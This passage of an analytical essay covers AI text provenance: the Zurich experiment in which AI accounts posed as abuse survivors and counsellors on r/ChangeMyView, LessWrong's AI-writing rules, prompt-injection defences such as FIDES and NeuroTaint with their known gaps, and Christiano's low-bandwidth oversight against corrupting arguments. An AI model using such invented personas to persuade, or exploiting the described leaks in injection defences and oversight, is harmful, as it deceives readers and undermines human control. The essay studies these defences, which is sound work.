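One policy would apply Biba's low-water mark to people, labeling everything a person says after using AI as tainted. It would catch Ruth's letter. But suppose three adults in ten write with AI and the label passes on in conversation. Someone who never uses AI but talks with ten people has a 3% chance ($0.7^{10}$) of avoiding the label. Readers would learn little from a label that common. The rule also ignores how strong the influence was, so a month of AI-drafted emails about plumbing would discredit Ruth's account of her daughter's grades.

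People already apply a limited form of this policy to advertising. In *Coping with high advertising exposure*, participants who had forgotten where a statement came from tended to guess that it came from an untrustworthy advertiser rather than a trustworthy source. This probably protects them from some advertising but also makes them doubt some true statements.

Under the opposite policy, which taints nothing that a person says, readers can overcount independent voices. If five neighbours make the same point and a reader lets each one double the odds that it is right, the odds rise by a factor of 32. But if all five got the point from one company's assistant and added nothing of their own, they should count as one voice, and the odds should only double. There is still a reasonable case for the policy, because people have always taken opinions from newspapers, teachers and friends without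 keeping records, and anyone can check whether grades differ between schools without knowing who first raised the matter.

Tainting nothing is still the better rule for people, since the alternative would discredit nearly everyone without informing anyone. The assistant is easier to examine. Jakesch and colleagues had people rate a sample of their assistants' suggestions, and 86% of the full sentences supported the intended side. An auditor could do the same with a commercial product. If balance means favouring each side equally often, a balanced assistant would support one particular side in at least 17 of 20 suggestions only about once in 780 samples. Deciding what counts as balanced is harder, particularly where the evidence favours one side.

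Developers can also correct a slant before users see it. Röttger and colleagues had a model write several drafts and used reward models to choose the one closest to the writer's own stance. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same selection method to make chatbots more persuasive. Choosing drafts by stance removed about 55% of the added extremity. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59%, so a company that competes for users has a reason to leave the slant in.

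## AI-written arguments on two discussion forums: r/ChangeMyView and LessWrong

An auditor can test a writing assistant by collecting its suggestions, but a discussion forum receives only finished text and an account name. Two forums have had to set rules for AI-written arguments with little more information than that. Reddit's r/ChangeMyView bans them unless the poster discloses them. LessWrong, where Dai and Christiano had their exchange, allows them in marked sections and rejects posts that look AI-written outside those sections.

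### The Zurich experiment

r/ChangeMyView has almost four million users, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A poster whose view changes awards a "delta" to the comment responsible. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used the forum to measure how persuasive AI is, replying to 1,061 posts through more than 30 accounts. Their software published the best of 16 drafts each time, after a random delay of at least ten minutes. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, their draft paper, they compared three versions of the software with human commenters.

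| Who or what wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that knew the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas before | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Tailoring made no clear difference, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, though the tailored version scored higher than 98% of users who had earned at least 30 deltas. The model that imitated past successes did about half as well as the others.

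These figures probably overstate the AI's advantage. The human rate averages over all direct replies, including careless ones, and the researchers excluded posts that their authors later deleted, which were more than half of the 1,061 posts. In a statement quoted in Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, they reported 137 deltas in total. The archive that the forum's moderators later released has 1,532 comments, so at most about 9% earned a delta, which is still roughly three times the human rate.

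r/ChangeMyView also suits a persuader unusually well because every post is a request for counterarguments. By contrast, the hidden chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* seldom had an opening to argue.

### Arguments from lives nobody had lived

Many of the accounts invented a personal history. The forum's moderators reported in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that one wrote as a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15. Others posed as a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

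Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, measured how common this was by having a language model classify the archived comments. The accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or a life experience, in 43% of comments. They appealed to personal experience in 65% and to outside sources, such as studies or laws, in 75%. Formal credentials appeared in only 4%. The accounts disagreed with the poster in 93% of comments and conceded something in 73%, so at least 65% did both. Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human counterarguments made no claim to authority.

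Some of this contrast comes from the method. Jaidka and Ahmed compared the AI comments with figures from other studies, not with human replies in the same discussions, and the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the poster's view. They also counted a comment as "targeting" an identity if it merely mentioned a group, such as teenagers in general, so their finding that 46% of comments did this is less worrying than it sounds.

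Provenance matters most for the appeals to personal experience. A reader can look up a study but usually has to take a stranger's word for what happened at work. The origin of testimony is part of the evidence, even if, as critics of origin-based rules object, an argument's origin is irrelevant to its merit. A reader who learned that no person had the experience described could discard the testimony and keep whatever reasoning was left.

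### How the forum found out

The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, after finishing it, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and pointed out that OpenAI had recently tested AI persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented.

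According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had already advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from the approved "values based arguments" to personalised ones without asking the committee again.

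The instructions for the profiling model included the false claim that the users had given informed consent. An intent disclosure that quoted those instructions word for word would have repeated the lie to readers. An auditor would have to check whether the claims in the instructions were true, as well as whether the quoted instructions matched the logs.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but it stood by its approval, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided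 not to publish.

The researchers wrote in their draft that no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI was writing the comments. This is weaker evidence that users were fooled than it seems, because one of the forum's rules makes people hesitate to call each other fake. The moderators had to explain that users could discuss the AI accounts under the announcement without breaking that rule. Reddit's own systems had flagged some of the accounts. The moderators listed 13 that were still active, which implies that Reddit had already removed about 20 for breaking its terms, apparently without realising that they belonged to an experiment.

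Removing an account prevents new comments but doesn't help people who have already read the old ones. The moderators therefore locked the remaining comments but left them readable, so that users could see what the AI had written and in what context. This soon became harder because Reddit banned accounts and hundreds of comments were deleted, until Reddit allowed the moderators to release the archive. Even with the archive, people who had read a discussion without commenting would have to remember it to know they had been exposed.

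### Proof of a person and proof of authorship

r/ChangeMyView already had a disclosure rule, but users took an unlabelled comment as human, so the researchers could defeat the rule by saying nothing. A system that could have stopped them would have had to treat every comment as unproven, as Perl's taint mode treats outside input, until its author showed that a person wrote it.

Reddit has taken only small steps towards this. In March 2026 it introduced an "[App]" label for permitted bots and began asking some accounts to prove that a human is behind them, for instance with a face scan on the user's own device. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes the chief executive, Steve Huffman, as saying that only accounts that seem "fishy" would be asked. Reddit doesn't ban using AI to write posts, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On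 Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), although individual communities can.

The default had not changed by November. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) estimates that about 40 cents of bought upvotes can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. A chatbot may then present an advertiser's text as what people on Reddit think, without even the name of the account that posted it.

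Checking that a person was behind every account would not have stopped the Zurich team, either. Its accounts were semi-automated, and a researcher read each comment before publication, so that researcher could have passed any camera check. The forum needed proof of who composed the words, which is much harder to get. Moderators could require a recording of each comment as its author typed it, but a determined cheat could retype an AI's draft with a few artificial pauses. To use watermarks, moderators would have needed a working detector for each model. Any strict check would also burden real survivors of abuse who write under a pseudonym to hide their identity.

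### LessWrong's closed sections

LessWrong is much smaller than Reddit, and its moderators review every new user's first post before it appears. Its first rules on AI text, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, date from March 2025 and created something close to a quarantine. An established author could put AI-written text of any quality in a collapsible section, as long as the author labelled it and the rest of the post made sense to someone who never opened it. Readers could follow the human argument first, then decide whether to open the section before seeing its contents. This avoids part of the problem with checking AI-written text by reading it.

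Outside such sections, authors had to vouch for everything. The moderators suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text and told authors to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. First-time writers could not use AI text at all. Authors who quoted a model to discuss its output had to name the model and say how they had prompted it. That last requirement comes closest to intent disclosure, but it applied only where the AI's text was the subject of the post.

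The rules also include a deliberate exception, which is still in force. An AI agent normally needs a human collaborator who puts in substantial effort and vouches for the result. But an agent may post alone if it has little-known information and has carefully concluded that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. The moderators expected this to apply mainly to secret systems at or beyond the known frontier of AI capability. Such a system might be the only possible source of a warning about itself. But it could also be the most persuasive author on the site, and the exception relies on the system's own judgement that people should read its post.

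### From closed sections to open blocks

*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced most of these rules in March 2026. In it, the moderators admitted that banning the typical style of AI assistants had in effect banned AI writing, and that they had enforced this ban fairly consistently on newcomers but very inconsistently on everyone else. Authors now put "LLM output" in a dedicated block that names the model.

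| How the text came about | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it and an AI edited it lightly | Main text |
| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments that an AI found | Main text |
| A person wrote it and an AI revised it substantially | Block |
| An AI wrote it and a person edited it | Block |

Denning's rule would mark all four. LessWrong tracks wording instead, which leaves out cases like the one in the second row. Readers criticised a prominent post about solar storms whose author had used AI for research, and one reported that an expert considered its plasma physics "mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended the post conceded that it probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, but he still thought its main point was sound and the complaints about AI research misplaced. Under the new rules, such a post needs no block if a person writes the sentences. One commenter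 said that knowing whether an AI had supplied the facts mattered far more to them than knowing who had chosen the words.

The blocks also weaken the quarantine because they show AI text in the body of the post, in a slightly different font, where readers see it without clicking. Authors can still use collapsible sections, but the new rules don't repeat the condition that the post must make sense without them.

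Several readers didn't notice the blocks. Some thought only the paragraph beside the model's name was AI-written. Another used a feed reader, which dropped the formatting and the label. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and designed the blocks, had made them subtle on purpose. He wanted curious readers to be able to find out where a passage came from, but feared that a conspicuous box would discourage authors from using it. Another moderator would have preferred the blocks to look like quotations, so that people skimming wouldn't mistake them for the author's own words.

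### Why the moderators care who wrote it

The moderators' main argument is that model-written text isn't the testimony of the person who publishes it. When someone writes that a result surprised them or that a claim seems doubtful, readers learn something about that person's beliefs and can ask follow-up questions. If a model wrote the sentence, the person who posted it may have to reply that they aren't that confident. The moderators take no position on whether a model can testify on its own behalf.

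They also have a practical reason. AI lets many people submit essays without checking whether they are true, and the moderators have to read them. In the discussion of the 2025 rules, one moderator said there were four or five AI-written submissions a day and that they were evidently much worse than the human ones. Another pointed out that readers can get AI text at any time, using a prompt that suits them, while human writing is comparatively scarce.

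Critics think LessWrong should judge posts by their quality. If an AI-written essay is accurate and useful, they argue, readers can vote it up, or the site can give such essays their own section. One user, who had received some upvotes for an AI-written critique he posted in 2023, asked how the moderators could know that nobody had since slipped a good AI post past them. The question is fair, because the moderators' judgement that AI posts are worse rests on the posts they recognised, and in Zurich's experiment nobody recognised the successful comments as AI-written.

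However, voting is a poor defence against optimized persuasion, because a vote measures whether readers liked or believed an argument, which is roughly what a persuader optimizes for. The accounts on r/ChangeMyView collected over 20,000 upvotes.

### A detector to back up the author's word

Since 2026, LessWrong has automatically rejected posts that score above a threshold on its AI detector, unless the AI text is in a block. It extended this rule from new users to established ones and lowered the threshold at the same time. The moderators did so partly because they don't trust authors to judge their own use of AI, having found that even respected users wrongly believed a heavily AI-edited text still expressed their own views. One moderator expected this to get worse as models become more persuasive. An author's promise to stand behind a text is a weak endorsement if the model has also influenced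 the author.

The case of Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, showed how hard it is to decide which posts need a block. He often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini turn the recording into prose that imitates his earlier writing, and then edits the result. As he read the rules, several of his most popular posts would have needed a block, which he thought readers would take as a sign that the text was worthless. He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. The moderators replied that his posts were fine. All four that he linked to had scored 0.0 on the detector, and Habryka said they hadn't seemed AI-written to him either. Habryka offered to check borderline posts before publication and let the writer skip the block.

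In practice, part of the test is whether a text looks AI-written. This is a reasonable way to keep out bad prose, but it catches careless AI users more easily than skilled ones. Someone running a persuasion campaign could rewrite each draft until it passed the detector. The rules also specify automatic rejection only for posts, and the Zurich accounts wrote comments.

Detectors also have to keep up with the models. A moderator wrote in 2025 that AI submissions had become much harder to recognise within a month or two, and that his quick style checks might stop working within months. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran the detector Fast-DetectGPT on 223,775 Reddit comments, and the only model it could reliably detect in them was GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Comments are hard to classify because they are short, but they are where persuasion on forums mostly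 happens.

### Who pays for the filter

Much of the burden of these rules falls on newcomers. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member describes reading the moderators' notes on rejected posts to learn the rules, and being surprised by how many had been rejected as suspected AI writing. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, and neither version of the rules gives an error rate. Suppose 25 people a day submit posts they wrote themselves, and the detector wrongly rejects 1% of them. About 90 honest writers a year would then be accused of using AI, which they couldn't easily disprove because few people keep a record of how they wrote an essay. Lowering the detector's threshold would increase that number, as would the spread of chatbot phrases into ordinary English.

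The moderators make no exceptions for people with disabilities or people writing in a second language. One non-native speaker objected that LessWrong expects polished English but forbids the tool that would help produce it. A moderator agreed that this was sad but said that the reason for using AI doesn't improve the text, and that the team didn't have time to check each person's reason. Another non-native speaker disagreed with the complaint and suggested asking a friend to proofread or accepting a few grammatical errors.

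On another forum, discussed in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a small team also found enforcement time-consuming and the arguments with users unpleasant. The forum's moderator now has an AI agent built on GPT-5.5 examine new members' topics, flag suspected AI writing and send a polite explanation. This saves time, but a language model now makes the first judgement about which new members' writing seems human.

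A careful author who discloses a few AI-written paragraphs may also lose readers to someone who hides their use of AI. One LessWrong user welcomed the blocks because they would show him whom to ignore. Habryka has considered letting authors show the prompt behind a block and how much they edited the output. Readers would learn more about purpose from these details than from a model's name, but authors with something to hide would have another reason not to use the block.

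## AI agents that quarantine untrusted text, and whether a person could be shielded the same way

A LessWrong reader who skims AI text to decide whether it is worth reading is already exposed to some of it. AI agents have a similar weakness, because an assistant that opens an email may obey an instruction that a stranger hid there. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Engineers have responded by dividing the work between two models, one that reads untrusted text but cannot act, and another that makes the decisions without seeing that text.

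### How FIDES books a hotel

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that quarantines untrusted text. In an ordinary agent, a language model reads the user's request and calls a tool, such as a web search. Software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which calls another tool or writes its reply. A hostile instruction in a search result therefore reaches the model alongside the user's words.

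In one of their examples, a user who is going to Paris asks the agent to look up a hotel's reviews and to book a room if the rating is above 4. FIDES handles the request like this:

1. It labels the data. The user's request is trusted, and the reviews are untrusted because an attacker could have written them. A separate label records who may read each item.
2. It compares the label on each part of a tool's result with the label on the conversation so far. If a part is less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable, which works like a closed box in memory. The planning model sees only the name on the box.
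3. The planner sends a question about the box to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The planner also sets the format of the answer, such as text, a number or true/false. The answer goes into a new box, which is untrusted too.
4. If the planner needs an answer to decide what to do next, it opens that box. Here it opens only the true/false answer to whether the rating is above 4.
5. Before a consequential action, such as a booking or a payment, ordinary program code checks the labels against a policy and blocks the action if they don't satisfy it.

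Opening the box in the fourth step would normally make the whole conversation untrusted, so the policy would block the booking. FIDES avoids this with a kind of endorsement based on data type. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, with true/false at the bottom, a choice from a fixed list above it and free text at the top. A policy can then allow an untrusted true/false answer but block untrusted text, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a true/false answer.

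The planner can also pass on untrusted text without reading it. If the user wants the latest emails forwarded to a colleague, the planner chooses the tool and the recipient, and the software inserts the text afterwards. The policy can require the choice of recipient to be trusted while allowing the message itself to be untrusted. This protects the agent from the emails, but the colleague still has to read them.

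### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, hidden instructions succeeded 152 times against a plain agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policy checks, and never against FIDES with the checks on.

A plain agent with labels and policy checks also stopped every attack, so on this benchmark the boxes and the quarantined model were necessary only for getting work done. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it, using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. The last column is a simple average of the other four.

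| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no protection | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84% |
| Plain, with labels and policy checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 61% |

The plain agent with labels does badly because the first untrusted result contaminates the conversation, and the policy then blocks most of what the agent tries to do. FIDES completes 16 percentage points more tasks than this agent (8 with GPT-4o). Costa and colleagues report that the extra machinery lowers task completion by 6.3 points, but they measured that with the policy checks turned off. With the checks on, FIDES completes 23 points fewer tasks than an agent with no protection.

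Much of the remaining loss comes from data-dependent tasks, in which the planner has to see the data before it can plan what to do. In many of the banking tasks, for instance, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the resulting payment because the instructions came from an untrusted file, even when the user wanted the agent to follow them. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks were data-dependent, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

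These runs also left the fourth step largely untested. Costa and colleagues did not force the quarantined model's answers into a fixed format, because few of the tasks seemed to need it. The claim that a true/false answer is safe to release therefore rests mainly on the argument about capacity.

Newer systems keep the labels for longer and apply them to more kinds of action. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner writes its complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker then follows the labels through every step. Unlike FIDES, SPA covers implicit flow, so if untrusted data decides which branch of the plan runs, everything in both branches counts as untrusted. Stored results keep their labels, so an invoice that the agent saves on Monday is still untrusted when the user asks the agent to pay it on Tuesday.

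Here too, the label checks greatly reduced useful work. Turning them on cut successful attacks from 0.4% to zero, but it also cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%. Most of the security had already come from fixing the plan in advance, so the labels added only a little. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the labels might have looked more worthwhile against an attack designed to exploit stored data.

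*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to the command line, where nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. The system runs each command in a sandbox and records which files and websites the command reads. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished, then applies them if the labels allow it and otherwise asks the user. It blocks suspicious network requests immediately, because nobody can recall data that has already left. Saved files keep their labels in later sessions.

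Flowsh made 5.8 times fewer approval requests per completed task on office-type work, and 22.5 times fewer on a programming benchmark, than a permissive sandbox that asked about everything it couldn't guarantee to be safe. Fewer requests matter because people soon approve them without much thought. Flowsh's task completion rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower than the sandbox's. When Flowsh ran without a user, none of the 19 test attacks succeeded.

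### Working out which inputs mattered

All of these systems must decide how to label a language model's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as an open problem, because a model may combine anything in its input with anything else. The safe rule is to give the output the label of its least trusted input. Under this rule, if an assistant consults twenty documents and one comes from an unknown website, its answer is labeled untrusted even if it ignored that document. This label creep explains why the plain agent with labels completed only 17% of the Slack tasks.

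Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. Suppose a model has written an answer $y$ from a set of documents $C$, and $C'$ contains only the trusted ones. Let $U$ measure how well the model predicts the words of $y$ from a given set of documents. The untrusted documents made little difference if

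$$U(y \mid C) - U(y \mid C') \le \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a small tolerance that the developer chooses. The system then throws $y$ away and has the model write a new answer from $C'$ alone, and only this new answer gets the trusted label. Even if the test was wrong about influence, the new answer can't contain text from a document that the model didn't see when writing it.

In tests with agent conversations, the method gave a less restrictive label than prompting the model to choose the label itself in more than 85% of cases. Across all three data sets, it found exactly the right label at least 75% of the time. Siddiqui and colleagues assume the labels on the original documents are correct, which is reasonable for a company's email server but much less so for the open web.

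*GIF* (2026) replaces the yes/no test with a measurement of how much each passage in the input influences the model's output. It slightly changes the passage's numerical representation and records how far the output probabilities shift. A developer could then set a threshold for how much influence to tolerate from untrusted text.

A reader can't use the permissive method directly, because they can't form an opinion as if they hadn't read an article they have just read. Their assistant could use it for them before they read anything. Suppose someone wants to know whether a proposed bypass would reduce traffic in their town, and a campaign has sent them an article about it. The assistant could answer the question from sources they already trust, answer it again with the article included, and report whether the answer changed. If it didn't, they can skip the article and lose little. The test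 can't distinguish new evidence from persuasive presentation, so if the answer did change, they still have to find out which the article contained.

### Tracing influence after the fact

Any label that follows data from tool to tool will miss some influence. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's logs afterwards to check whether untrusted text affected an action. It looks for untrusted text that was reworded, influenced a decision or came back from memory days later.

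To find reused content, NeuroTaint adds a unique code to each untrusted text and checks whether the code appears in the agent's action. It also looks for shared strings of characters, and then for passages with a similar meaning in case the agent has paraphrased the text. If these checks find nothing, it tests whether the text influenced the action without being copied. It replaces the untrusted text in the log with a neutral phrase, such as "No relevant information found", and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the same action. NeuroTaint also saves a graph of past events between sessions, so it can connect a note stored on Monday to a report written on Thursday.

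Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which untrusted text influenced the final action in exactly half.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced actions it missed, out of 200 | 13 | 92 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Combined score for precision and recall (F1) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

FIDES did about as well as chance, but the comparison is unfair because Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint is meant to detect. FIDES is meant to block risky actions, whether or not untrusted text caused them. On an older benchmark where the task is only to identify unsafe actions, both systems scored above 0.99. NeuroTaint analyzes completed logs, so it can't block actions.

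Ten of its 13 misses involved meaning that had faded through repeated paraphrase or a delay in memory. Most false alarms came from outputs that only shared a topic with the untrusted text or that the model could have written from general knowledge. Both problems would be worse for someone auditing a person's opinions, because people paraphrase constantly and keep no log.

Experiments with a control group are the human counterpart of the neutral-text test. In the studies of writing assistants by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote unaided showed what opinions would have been without the biased suggestions. But these experiments measure a group average, so they can't establish whether Ruth, the parent in the earlier example, would have written to her school board about standardized tests if the assistant had suggested something else.

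### What the user is left to read

FIDES protects the agent's actions by running a policy check before tool calls. By default, Costa and colleagues treat the reply to the user as inconsequential, so the check doesn't cover it and manipulated text can reach the user.

Costa and colleagues state that they don't protect against one of the AgentDojo attacks, in which a hidden instruction tells the assistant to say that a certain place is "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit". They exclude it because it changes only the text of the reply, without altering what the agent does or leaking private data. But for someone choosing where to stay, it is successful persuasion delivered by their own assistant.

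The recommendation keeps its untrusted label, just as a summary of an untrusted email remains untrusted however carefully the quarantined model wrote it. The designers suggest that an application could show the label to the user or block the text. In the Paris example, FIDES left the summary of the reviews in a variable, so the reply contained the variable's name instead of the summary. Girrens and Wang treat the screen as a sink with its own policy. Their system replaces any item that fails the policy with a redaction mark and shows the rest.

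Labels and redaction are choices that readers already had. A label puts a warning beside the text, and such warnings had mixed results in experiments. Redaction is Biba's strict integrity, which protects readers by blocking the untrusted text. If someone asks for a summary of the campaign's case for the bypass and gets a redaction mark, they learn only that the campaign sent something.

None of the guarantees cover whether the data is true, either. A trusted label means that the data came from an approved source, which can still make mistakes, and an untrusted review may be accurate. The quarantined model can also be wrong, because the hostile text it reads can manipulate it. Costa and colleagues mention an email containing an instruction to return an empty summary. The agent would send that empty summary to the user's colleague without breaking the policy, because the email didn't influence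 whether a message was sent or who received it.

Even for actions, the formal guarantee in FIDES covers only explicit flow. Costa and colleagues argue that a guarantee against implicit flow would rule out almost everything useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that tracking that ignores control flow is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. Persuasion is such a case, because the text a person reads as information also affects what they decide to do.

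### One bit, four bits and a thousand

The fixed answer format is the most promising part of FIDES for a human reader, because it limits what a text's author can convey to the reader. Suppose the voter in the bypass example never opens the campaign's article. Instead, a quarantined model reads it and can answer only in formats the voter chose. An answer picked from $n$ possible answers carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits.

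| What the voter allows through | Possible messages | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One topic from a list of 16 | 16 | 4 bits |
| Twenty yes/no answers | About a million | 20 bits |
| A 200-word summary | About $2^{1000}$ | About 1,000 bits |

The last row uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries roughly one bit per letter, with about five letters to a word. A persuader who controls the summary can choose its examples, order and tone. A persuader limited to a yes/no answer can't tell a moving story, raise a new subject or ask for a donation, and the voter has already chosen the question.

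But capacity only limits how many different messages a persuader can send, and two possible messages may be enough to persuade someone. Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that the bypass will or won't reduce traffic. They ask their assistant whether independent evidence supports the campaign's claim, and they believe it answers such questions correctly nine times out of ten, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". A "yes" raises their confidence in the claim from 50% to 90%. If the article can trick the quarantined model into answering "yes" regardless of the evidence, the voter will reach 90% even when the evidence doesn't support the claim.

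They can allow for this. If they think there is an even chance that the article has fooled the model, a "yes" should move them only to 63%. That is sensible, but they will then give the same small weight to a "yes" from a model that hasn't been fooled. Many participants in the labelling experiments similarly discounted sound arguments. Asking ten copies of the same model won't help much, since an article that fools one will probably fool them all.

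The hotel example has the same weakness. An attacker who wants the booking can plant enough positive reviews to raise the rating above 4, so that the truthful answer to the planner's question becomes "true". The attack needs no hidden instruction. Only one bit reaches the planner, but it determines which hotel the user stays at and pays.

The information in small answers also adds up. Under FIDES's rule for combining labels, two true/false answers together still have the type true/false, although they carry two bits. Twenty such answers would keep the same type but could distinguish a million messages. A voter who used this method every day would need a running total of the bits from each campaign and a way to decide how many are too many.

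The method works best when the reader can easily check the short answer. For example, a reader can look at one line to verify a yes/no answer to "Does the article name a source for its traffic forecast?" The question "Is the forecast sound?" also has a yes/no answer, but verifying it could take a traffic engineer a week.

### Showing an overseer only small messages

Several years before his exchange with Dai, Christiano proposed protecting people in much this way. He was planning to train AI systems with human judgement by having many copies of an overseer split a hard question into parts and work on them together. The copies would be AI systems trained to answer as the overseer would. He worried that a clever argument might persuade a copy to sabotage the work. The same argument would persuade every other copy that saw it. He used the term "security amplification" for the task of combining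 copies into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

His solution, which became known as low-bandwidth oversight, was to keep any member from seeing the whole input. A member might receive the question "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?", where each bracket stands for a statement held by other members. The member could ask the others narrow questions about those statements without reading them. The brackets serve the same purpose as the boxes in FIDES, although Costa and colleagues took their design from a pattern for AI assistants that the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023.

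To argue that this could be safe, Christiano needed a measure of how hard an attack is to find. He imagined generating questions at random by every method he might reasonably use, and wrote $\mu(Q)$ for the probability of getting a particular question $Q$. The complexity of the question is then

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

so a question that comes up often is simple, and one that would take an enormous search to find is complex. Suppose the simplest message that could corrupt a person has complexity $k_A$. If the group can break every question into pieces simpler than $k_A$, no member ever sees a message that could corrupt them.

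A piece of a question is simpler than the original if it could have come from many other questions. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. Christiano calculates that if a question splits into 16 pieces, each piece has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

He also considered how to test the assumption. A person who looks at a new random question every 30 seconds can cover about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people can cover two million. He thought a team that also did some deliberate searching for dangerous questions could check the equivalent of 100 million. He felt fairly safe about showing an overseer messages from a set of $10^8$ possibilities and quite unsafe about $10^{30}$, but didn't know where between them attacks would begin.

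These limits are about 27 and 100 bits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the lower limit allows any two-word phrase, and the upper limit allows between seven and eight words. The 200-word summary in the table has ten times the capacity that Christiano considered unsafe. His numbers were guesses about a careful, well-briefed overseer who answers each question without remembering earlier ones. An ordinary reader who remembers yesterday's messages would presumably need stricter limits.

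### What an overseer loses

People know many things that they can use only when they see a whole problem. Dai gave translation as an example. A bilingual person can translate a French sentence at a glance but can't fully explain how, so a group whose members each see one or two words will translate it worse. Christiano conceded that after enough rounds of splitting the task, the group might not know French at all and would have to work from a dictionary.

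A more radical description of the loss is that an overseer who can receive only a finite set of messages could be replaced by a written list of answers to them. Anyone who doubts that a very long list, consulted repeatedly, could do philosophy should also doubt that a group of such overseers could. People would have to work out explicitly how good reasoning proceeds before the system could use it. That is a problem of metaphilosophy, which Dai later raised as an objection to the message filter.

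Christiano had some evidence that splitting could recover more than one might expect. In a game he played three times, two debaters argued about what was in a picture that the judge couldn't see. One debater might say it showed a cat because it had pointed ears, then support this with claims about lines and angles, until the dispute came down to a single pixel, which the judge could look at. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily. But many moral or political arguments don't come down to anything a judge could check as directly as a pixel.

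Christiano also identified an attack that splitting might never remove. An argument could be convincing when someone reads it, when they examine each step in the abstract, and when they examine that examination. He found it hard to think of a bad argument with this property, and he wasn't sure it would count as manipulative, since the person would endorse every stage of their own persuasion.

He later added a note to his proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that his way of splitting up questions clearly couldn't work on its own. In the 2021 exchange with Dai, he relied on a different defence: AI systems that read the whole message and warn the user about it. The idea of passing only small answers to the decision-maker has become part of agent security. It is easier to apply there because an agent that books hotels needs to understand much less than an overseer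 who judges arguments.

A human reader would lose competence at the most valuable kind of reading, which is reading to find out what one has overlooked. The voter can ask whether the article names a source, which year the traffic figures come from or whether it mentions the cost, but they have to think of each question first. If the article's best point is that the bypass would cut a village off from its school, and they never thought to ask about schools, no number of yes/no answers about traffic will reveal it. In the terms that Costa and colleagues use, this kind of reading is a data-dependent task, which FIDES often has to refuse.

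The voter could let the quarantined model choose the topic from a list of 16, which might include "access to schools". That would let through four bits of information and show the voter where to look. They could then ask the school or the council about the road without reading the campaign's account of it.

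## Windows' mark on downloaded files and what users do with its warnings

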